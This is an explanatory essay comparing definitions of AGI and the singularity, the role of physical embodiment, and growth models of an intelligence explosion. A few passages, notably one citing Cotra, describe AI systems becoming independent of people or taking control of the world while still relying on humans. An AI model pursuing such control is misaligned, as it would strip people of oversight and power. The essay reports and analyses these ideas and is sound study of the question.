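# AGI, the Singularity, and Whether Embodied AI Would Mark a Threshold

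## The question and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Most definitions count only cognitive tasks, which a person can do by thinking and communicating, including through a computer, without directly moving physical objects. The singularity is a hypothesised transition in which technological change becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Writers and executives often use the two terms interchangeably, although AGI is a property of a system and the singularity is a change in the world over time. This blurs two questions. The first is whether building AGI would set off a singularity. The second is whether AI that can act and sustain itself through machines in the physical world would differ in kind from earlier AI or only be more capable.

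It is easy to find published writing that confuses AGI with the singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a book about the future of AI, first defines the singularity as "the anticipated creation of Artificial General Intelligence". A few lines later, it describes the singularity as a radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by the emergence of AIs more intelligent than people. The first definition equates the singularity with creating advanced AI, while the second makes it a consequence. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, put the singularity in the headline and "superhuman AI" in the line beneath, as though a delay to one were a delay to the other. The literature also uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out. Superintelligence is a third concept, meaning AI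 far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Executives' remarks are harder to interpret. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. By December, Altman was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Read literally, the two remarks conflict, because the later one places the singularity in the future. It is hard to say which was wrong because, as Sanders notes, the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

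Claims about AGI can be just as loose. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman's phrase describes a period of history, which is also how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "singularity". In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*, he explains it as "the era that we're in".

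### A level and an event

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis described AGI as the technology and the singularity as the period in and around its arrival. Marr (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What Is The Singularity And Are We There Yet?*: "AGI is a level of capability. The singularity is what could happen next."

In principle, a tester could establish AGI at a single date by giving one system a wide enough set of tasks and comparing its results with people's. Establishing a singularity would require measurements at several dates, since it takes two to calculate a rate of change and at least three to tell whether that rate is rising. The technical literature mostly keeps this distinction between a level of capability and a pattern of change. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of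 the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "singularity", in its strict sense, for a pattern of growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists AGI as the middle of three levels of capability, between narrow AI and superintelligence, and describes the singularity by the pace of technological change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI that speeds up its own improvement, likewise tests for a singularity by whether a quantity grows fast enough, whatever level it starts from.

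A system that could do every desk job as well as the person who now holds it would be AGI on most definitions. It would keep accounts, draft contracts, write software and design next year's computer chips. But people would still dig the quartz out of the ground, run the factories that turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, construct the buildings that house the chips, and keep the power stations running. Even if the system finished a better chip design in an afternoon, the factory would still need workers and months to make the chip.

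Change in that world might speed up beyond recognition if desk work was the main thing holding progress back and is now cheap. Or the shortage might just move to manual labour and machines. Calling the system AGI leaves both possibilities open. A singularity might also occur without AGI, since the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea, allowed that people with technologically enhanced brains might bring one about.

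AGI and the singularity are easily confused because many people think AGI would cause the singularity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that if AI reaches a human level of intelligence, it could itself develop AI that surpasses that level. When people shorten this claim, the condition is easily lost. Some definitions also make a level of ability part of the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, take from Vinge a singularity with two features: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and it repeatedly improves itself. Using "singularity" only for the process of self-improvement lets us ask whether reaching that level of intelligence would be enough to start it.

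### Agents, actuators and bodies

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions. People disagree about whether the goals have to be the system's own, but the AI industry avoids the dispute by using the word in a modest sense, to mean a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model produces a next step, such as a command to run. The software runs the command, adds the result to the description and returns everything to the model. The loop repeats until the task is finished. As Riemer and Peter stress, the goal is outside the model, and the software has to supply it again on every pass.

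An agent of this kind can do a great deal by writing code, sending messages, placing orders and making payments. But it can't do physical work itself, such as installing a pump it has ordered.

Fitting the pump takes an actuator, a part or machine that turns a control signal into physical movement. The motor in a robot's wrist is one, and so is the hydraulic ram on a digger. Sensors do the reverse job and turn events in the world into signals. An embodied system is an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through machinery it controls. Nothing in this requires legs or a face. A self-driving car qualifies, and so would a single AI driving fifty trucks around a mine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI might change bodies much as people change vehicles and tools, and that its body might be a swarm of robots spread over large distances. (They also count bodies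 in virtual worlds, which move nothing physical.)

Some cases are borderline. Every AI is physical in the sense that it runs on chips, but a chip that only computes has no effect on the world until something else acts on its output. Another case is a system that emails a technician, who then opens a valve. The technician could have refused, and the system itself controls no machinery. An AI with money or skill at persuasion might get a lot of physical work done this way, but it would not be embodied, and the work would stop if people stopped cooperating.

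### Having an ability and putting it to use

An AI system's ability to do a job is distinct from its deployment, meaning its actual use in the places where the work happens. The desk-work system might know how to run a power station without running any. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, that developers could build AI capable of running everything it depends on while people went on building and maintaining the power plants because nobody had handed that work over. If those people vanished, the AI might struggle to get robots built and in place before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way around the problem.

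In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies a standard scheme for the spread of technologies to the same gap, separating invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor with a language model built in is an innovation, meaning a product people can use. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further as people adapt what they do to the new tool. Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products" even in software, which requires no physical construction.

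Physical work widens the gap because it requires robots as well as software. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying among the advantages of digital intelligence, since a computer can duplicate a program along with everything it has learned. Once one copy can keep accounts, a million can, given enough chips and enough firms willing to use them. But copies that know how to repair an electrical transformer can't do so until there are robots on site, which people or machines must first build.

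For the same reason, "ability" needs a little care when the task is physical. A system with no arm might be able to weld if it had one. Whether it "can weld" depends on which equipment the speaker has in mind, and people sometimes disagree about what AI can do only because they assume different equipment.

### What makes a change a threshold

A threshold is a point past which something new becomes possible or a process starts to follow a different rule. The size of a change does not determine whether it is a threshold.

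A lump of uranium is a clear example of a threshold. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three more. Some of these escape through the surface of the lump, some end up in nuclei that don't split, and the rest split other nuclei. The outcome depends on a single ratio, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If the ratio is 0.9, a hundred splittings lead to ninety, then eighty-one, and the reaction dies out, with the expected number falling to about 0.5 after fifty rounds. If the ratio is 1.1, a hundred splittings lead to more than eleven thousand after fifty rounds, and the number keeps growing until the fuel runs low or blows itself apart. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so fewer neutrons escape and the ratio goes up. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which the ratio reaches exactly 1.

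As fissile material approaches critical mass, the ratio of new fissions to old rises smoothly, but once it reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself instead of dying out. So neither smooth progress nor a dramatic advance shows whether a threshold lies ahead. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 is a big improvement, but the reaction still dies out. Growth can also be slow after the threshold is crossed. At a ratio of 1.001, the reaction takes about seven hundred rounds to double.

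Exponential growth contains no threshold. A quantity that doubles every year follows the same rule in its tenth year as in its first, even if the later increases look startling. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from growth in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Moving from one pattern to the other would be a threshold because the rule would change.

Other thresholds are crossed only when the last part is in place, just as a bridge carries no traffic across a river until it is complete. AI that could do all but one of the jobs a power grid can't run without would still depend on whoever did the last one. Such a threshold can be clearly defined in theory but hard to see in practice. Planned Obsolescence anticipates a period in which people still do scattered tasks among a great many robots, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

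### Four claims about embodiment

People who say that embodied AI would be a turning point can mean any of four things.

- The precondition version: there is no general intelligence without a body. A system that never acts on the world and feels the result may get very good at many tasks, but it will not become AGI.
- The agency version: there is no real agent without a body. A bodiless system may plan and carry out long tasks, but the goals are somebody else's, because nothing is at stake for it.
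- The independence version: embodiment is what would let AI stop needing people. With machines able to do all the physical work it relies on, AI could keep going if nobody were left to help.
- The growth version: embodiment matters once machines can make the machines that make them, because production could then expand without waiting for human labour.

These versions are logically separate, though writers often treat them as one. Riemer and Peter say both that human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs, which underlies the precondition version, and that an AI model has no stake in anything, which underlies the agency version. A reader could accept the second claim without the first, and think that a bodiless system might answer any question as well as a person could but still want nothing.

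A weaker claim is also easy to mistake for the precondition version. Hassabis told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", which is a claim about what a system must know. The precondition version is about whether the system can learn this from video, for example, or has to learn it by handling things.

Someone else might reject both of those versions, holding that software alone can be generally intelligent and an agent in the full sense, and still accept the independence version because software can't replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. "Body" means something different here. A single robot that learns by bumping into furniture might be enough for the precondition version, but the independence version would require something like an entire industrial system, from the mine to the power line. No single machine in that system would need to be clever.

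Independence and growth are also separate properties. In the case of machines, the ratio from the uranium example is the number of new machines that existing ones build for each one that wears out. If the ratio is exactly 1 and people do none of the work, the machines are independent but their number never grows. If the ratio is 2 but people supply one component that the machines can't make, the number of machines grows quickly until people stop supplying it. Neither case shows whether people or machines are in charge, since, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

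## How AGI is defined, and why most definitions leave out the body

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), in which Gubrud feared an arms race between countries whose weapons factories no longer needed workers. Gubrud defined the term as AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The examples include running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The term therefore covered heavy industry from the start, but Gubrud's systems replace the human brain, and the definition leaves open who or what does the physical work.

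*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term back to Gubrud but quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound much less physical.

The phrase caught on through a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing in the early 2000s. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel took it without much enthusiasm, and heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve unforeseen ones. It doesn't compare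 AGI with humans or mention physical work.

### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). The definition compares these systems with whoever does each job now, such as a programmer for programming and a nurse for nursing, so no individual person would meet it.

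The charter does not exclude physical work, and a great deal of paid work is physical. How much of it an AGI would have to do depends on how we measure "most". An AI confined to a computer might do more than half the work of a rich country if we count by wages, but well under half the world's work if we count by workers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, mentions a stricter definition that forecasters often use, under which AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. It's hard to see how AI could do that without machines that cook, build and repair things.

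Economic definitions also mix ability with cost. Aguilera Briones points out that a machine may displace a worker because of cost and scale, without matching human thinking at all, and that it may match people at tasks nobody pays for.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. One scale is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and the other is performance, which rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The upper levels correspond to percentiles of skilled adults, with "competent" at the median. The paper rates autonomy separately, so a system that only answers when prompted can still reach a high level. The tasks are non-physical, because Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but is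 not a prerequisite for AGI. They rated the language models of the time "emerging" and thought "competent" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow from human intelligence testing. To count as AGI, a system must have at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and be at least as good at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results tend to rise and fall together. The AGI score has ten parts, each worth 10%:

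- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have long since replaced both, but GPT-5's results show that the method can detect uneven abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

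The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that in an ordinary average, strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati uses a family of averages instead. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a number p:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. For example, scores of 100 and 25 give 62.5 at p = 1, 50 as p approaches 0, and 40 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (on Fourati's figures) to 24%. Part of the drop comes from how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the whole average zero when p is 0 or lower, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result.

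*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Yet Reynolds's illustrative weights, based mostly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give memory storage only 7%. Applying those weights to GPT-5's published scores raises its total to about 64%. So GPT-5 could be rated 24%, 57% or 64% of the way to AGI from essentially the same test results. Reynolds also proposes testing a system again after a delay to see whether it has kept its abilities and anything it learned, which seems more useful.

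François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, rather than as the sum of what it can already do. The human comparison is an ordinary person seeing the same puzzle for the first time. Early versions of the test used coloured grids with a hidden rule. The current one, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. None of the tests involves physical work. Critics argue that a system could get good at this type of puzzle without being generally intelligent.

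The framework from Burnell, Legg and colleagues also has ten parts, though not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. AI systems are compared with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's result for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The framework has no overall score, but Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. For now the framework is a plan for testing, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social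 cognition are still scarce.

### The reason for leaving out the body

Hendrycks and colleagues say they omit motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind rather than the equipment through which it senses and moves. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a poor gripper may be to blame when a system drops a cup, and someone who loses the use of their hands does not become less intelligent. Convenience probably matters as well, because a tester can send the same written questions to any model but would need a robot to test whether it can pour tea.

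In practice, though, the body is hard to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues include writing speed, reaction time and "pointer fluency" in their speed section. Pointer fluency is how quickly and accurately the test-taker can move a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Most people need a working hand to do this, although software can do it without a motor.

Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, include moving a body in their framework for measuring cognitive ability. They list motor movements under generation, alongside speech, text and computer control, and their detailed taxonomy defines motor control as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". Motor control covers carrying out an action, which they separate from deciding which action to attempt. Their detailed list omits touch, smell and the sense of temperature, although they think all three could help a system that cooks or works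 in manufacturing. This is slightly odd, because the list includes controlling a hand but not feeling what the hand is holding. They also leave open how to combine the abilities within a faculty, so a system with no motor control might still do well on generation through its text and speech.

There is a good case for including motor control, because "motor skill" covers both the quality of the equipment and the skill of whatever controls it. Carrying a full cup across a room takes constant prediction and correction, which a brain or computer program does rather than muscles or motors. The reason Hendrycks and colleagues give justifies ignoring a bad gripper, but not a system that would drop the cup even with a perfect gripper.

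### Tests that require physical work

Some proposed tests of AGI do require a body. AGI Society's list includes one from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee, water, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use the coffee maker. Most adults could do this without special training, but an AI that can only describe the steps would fail.

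The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a long Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The car condition assumes that the system has suitable actuators, so it tests control rather than the quality of the developer's robot. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Ajeya Cotra use more demanding milestones, which depend on whether AI could carry on without people.

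### How far the dates move

Forecasts can shift by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The 69-year gap mostly shows that researchers answer differently when a question is about whole jobs. It does not measure the difficulty of physical work or the time robots would need to catch up with software, because "every task" already includes plumbing and surgery. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, and the two dates ought to be about the same. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points to another large framing effect in the same survey, in which the answers changed depending on whether researchers gave a probability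 for a certain year or a year for a certain probability.

Newer forecasts give much earlier dates. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028. The group's own model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, a narrower milestone with no physical component. None of these figures isolates the effect of physical work either. To measure that, researchers would have to ask similar groups of people two versions of the same question that differ only in whether they include physical tasks.

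### One model and one scientist

Two cases show how much the definitions disagree. One is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work. The other is an imaginary scientist who has a first-rate mind but is completely paralysed, and communicates through an eye tracker and a speech synthesiser. The verdicts in the table come from reading each definition literally.

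| Definition or test | GPT-6 Astra | Paralysed scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Not shown for running a mine or a factory | Could run a mine by giving orders, but not fly a plane by hand |
| Goertzel's book | Arguable, depending on what counts as self-understanding | Passes |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown, and the office-work scores count against it | Fails, as any single person would |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Unclear without a new rating | Probably passes, since physical tasks don't count |
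| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown; GPT-5 got 57% | Falls just short of 100% because of writing and pointer speed |
| Chollet | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but there is no pass mark for AGI | Does well, given a way to enter moves |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unknown, since the tests are unfinished | Does well on most faculties but may lose ground on generation |
| Coffee test | Cannot attempt it without a robot | Fails |
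| Metaculus question | Not shown for the model car | Fails by hand, but might pass by directing robot arms |

The scientist would fail the charter's definition even without paralysis, since no one person outperforms people at most jobs, but fails the coffee test only because of paralysis. Anyone who is sure that the scientist has general intelligence therefore has to treat passing the coffee test as evidence of general intelligence, not as a requirement for it.

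Both cases also depend on what counts as part of the system. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% when the same model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent, but the scientist would fail every test in the table without a speech synthesiser and an eye tracker.

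### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman was vague about what the "AGI era" meant. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

In a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego had already made a more careful case that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, who covered the article for the university, explains that they begin by removing conditions that people don't meet. General intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does, or exceed human ability.

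Chen and colleagues then look at evidence in tiers, much as we do when judging other people. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we ask no more than this of anyone. To the objection that language models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. The example is a good argument against requiring AGI to be able to move, but a weaker one against the view that a mind has to develop through a body, since Hawking grew up with a healthy one.

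*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article by Chen and colleagues, disputes some of the article's details but objects mainly to the question it asks. Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" interchangeably. The difference matters because people attach forecasts, investments and fears to AGI that they don't attach to general intelligence in the ordinary sense. Someone could agree that a chatbot is generally intelligent, in the way most adults are, without expecting it to transform the economy.

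Early supporters of the term disagree among themselves too. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser spoke to two of them and to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. He considers early language models general, even though they were not very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

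Goertzel told Musser that Astra saves time but lacks a creative spark. That criticism may not apply to AI in general. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. But AGI Society reasonably argues that an ability shown by one system should not be credited to another, even if the same company built both.

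Results from tests that resemble ordinary work support the sceptics. Astra scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath but far lower on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. 吴 concludes that Astra can come close to people or beat them when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still fails often when a process is long and its goals are vague.

Most adults would probably struggle with specialised professional tasks too. So the scores are some evidence that Astra doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which compares AI with the people who do each job. They are much weaker evidence against the view of Chen and colleagues, who compare AI with people in general. By their standard, there is a good case that AGI has arrived.

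### A contested term

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not necessarily settle how AGI should be defined. Definitions based on economic output, a profile of mental abilities and the efficiency of learning measure different things. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, one that competent people go on disputing because applying it involves a value judgement. "Democracy" and "art" are standard examples. Calling something intelligent is partly praise, and people differ about which abilities deserve it.

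Aguilera Briones gives the example of the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance can support this claim if the tasks are broad enough. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult, but it cannot support the claim because it requires a match on every ability, and the models they tested could not store long-term memories. Someone can therefore combine the demanding-sounding comparison from Hendrycks and colleagues with the easier pass mark from the task-based definition.

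Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and concedes that nobody has checked whether others would score them the same way. One score looks wrong because the charter loses marks for leaving autonomy unstated, although its definition includes "highly autonomous". The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of definition can have consequences, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft showed. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI would reportedly decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration, and that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. By April 2026 they had changed the terms again, so that Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

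Gallie's idea may also make the dispute look more permanent than it is. People argue about whether current models are AGI because the models meet only some of the definitions. If a single system could do most jobs better than people, remember what it learned while doing them, and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the choice of definition would hardly matter.

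## What the singularity means

People disagree about what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. Their disagreements about the singularity are over what would happen, what would cause it and how fast it would go. Most of those disagreements go back to four writers.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary for the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form.

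Ulam devotes one sentence to this. The wording is his paraphrase, though writers, including Transpolitica, often quote it as von Neumann's own. The sentence gives technology in general as the cause and mentions neither thinking machines nor a date. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men knew the term, and it is a good image for an unpredictable future, but Ulam doesn't explain the phrase, and "essential" may only mean "fundamental".

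The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more specific cause. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini includes in an online collection of quotations, Good wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument gives the order of events but not their speed, since each new design might take a day or a decade. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that has proved much more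 accurate than the date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a much more widely read essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay lists four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which without superhuman minds would only produce a glut of technical riches. With superhuman minds, change might come "in the blink of an eye", and Vinge asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two.

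Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the 2030 limit in 2008, barring a catastrophe, so the forecast has about four years left. He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica quotes the book's definition of the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" and its impact so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil's explanation is closer to von Neumann's than to Good's, because he expects advances across technology as a whole to speed up further advances, producing exponential growth. He also expects people to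 merge with their machines rather than be left behind. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the merger. Kurzweil kept both dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

On Kurzweil's timetable, the world would have AGI for sixteen years before the singularity. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, more intelligent ones would soon follow.

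### Three ideas under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three:

- Accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming.
- The event horizon, which he associates with Vinge. Minds smarter than ours would create a future that we can't foresee.
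- The intelligence explosion, which he associates with Good. Smarter minds would make still smarter minds.

Any of these could be true without the others. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, and the regularity made the next chip easier to predict, so change accelerated without creating a horizon. Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to illustrate a horizon without accelerating change. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to predict its moves, and this would be just as true if technology had not advanced since.

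Accelerating change doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Technology sped up in the twentieth century partly because there were more scientists with better instruments, without any redesign of the human brain. An explosion could also happen without earlier acceleration, if progress was slow for a century until somebody found a single algorithm that lets an AI improve itself.

As for the last pair, a brain implant might make a few people far cleverer than anyone alive today, but not clever enough to improve the implant. Their actions would be hard to predict, but there would be no intelligence explosion. An AI might also make itself a thousand times more capable while keeping a goal that everyone knows. If the goal is to win at chess, we could predict that it would win, but not any of its moves.

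The chess case also counts against the strongest version of the event horizon, in which the future after superhuman AI is "absolutely unpredictable". A post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* makes the similar point that ants might predict some of what we do without understanding us at all.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends a smooth trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, has to assume that this AI will neither surprise us nor speed anything up.

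### Steady doubling and runaway doubling

One common kind of mathematical singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity. Whether growth leads to one depends on how the speed of growth changes with size. Let x be the size of something, such as the speed of the best computers, and t be time.

In exponential growth, x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = x

Doubling x takes ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time, whatever the value of x. Because the doubling time is constant, x is finite at every date.

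Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the size:

dx/dt = x²

The time from x to 2x is now 1/x − 1/(2x), which is 1/(2x), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. The total in years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years, at the end of which x has no finite value.

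The table compares the two kinds of growth. Both quantities start at 1 and take a year to double for the first time.

| Years | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | No finite value |

Six months in, the runaway quantity is actually the smaller one. An observer who looked only at the sizes would pick the wrong curve.

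Any power above 1, not just 2, makes x infinite in a finite time. With a power of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to just under fifteen years. But shrinking doubling times don't guarantee this result. If the doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so x grows faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

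Critics and supporters often miss this distinction. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the whole story is wrong, but in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) he begins by deriving the singularity from the idea of exponential growth, "work[ed] through to its logical conclusion". But a quantity that keeps growing exponentially gets larger without ever reaching a singularity.

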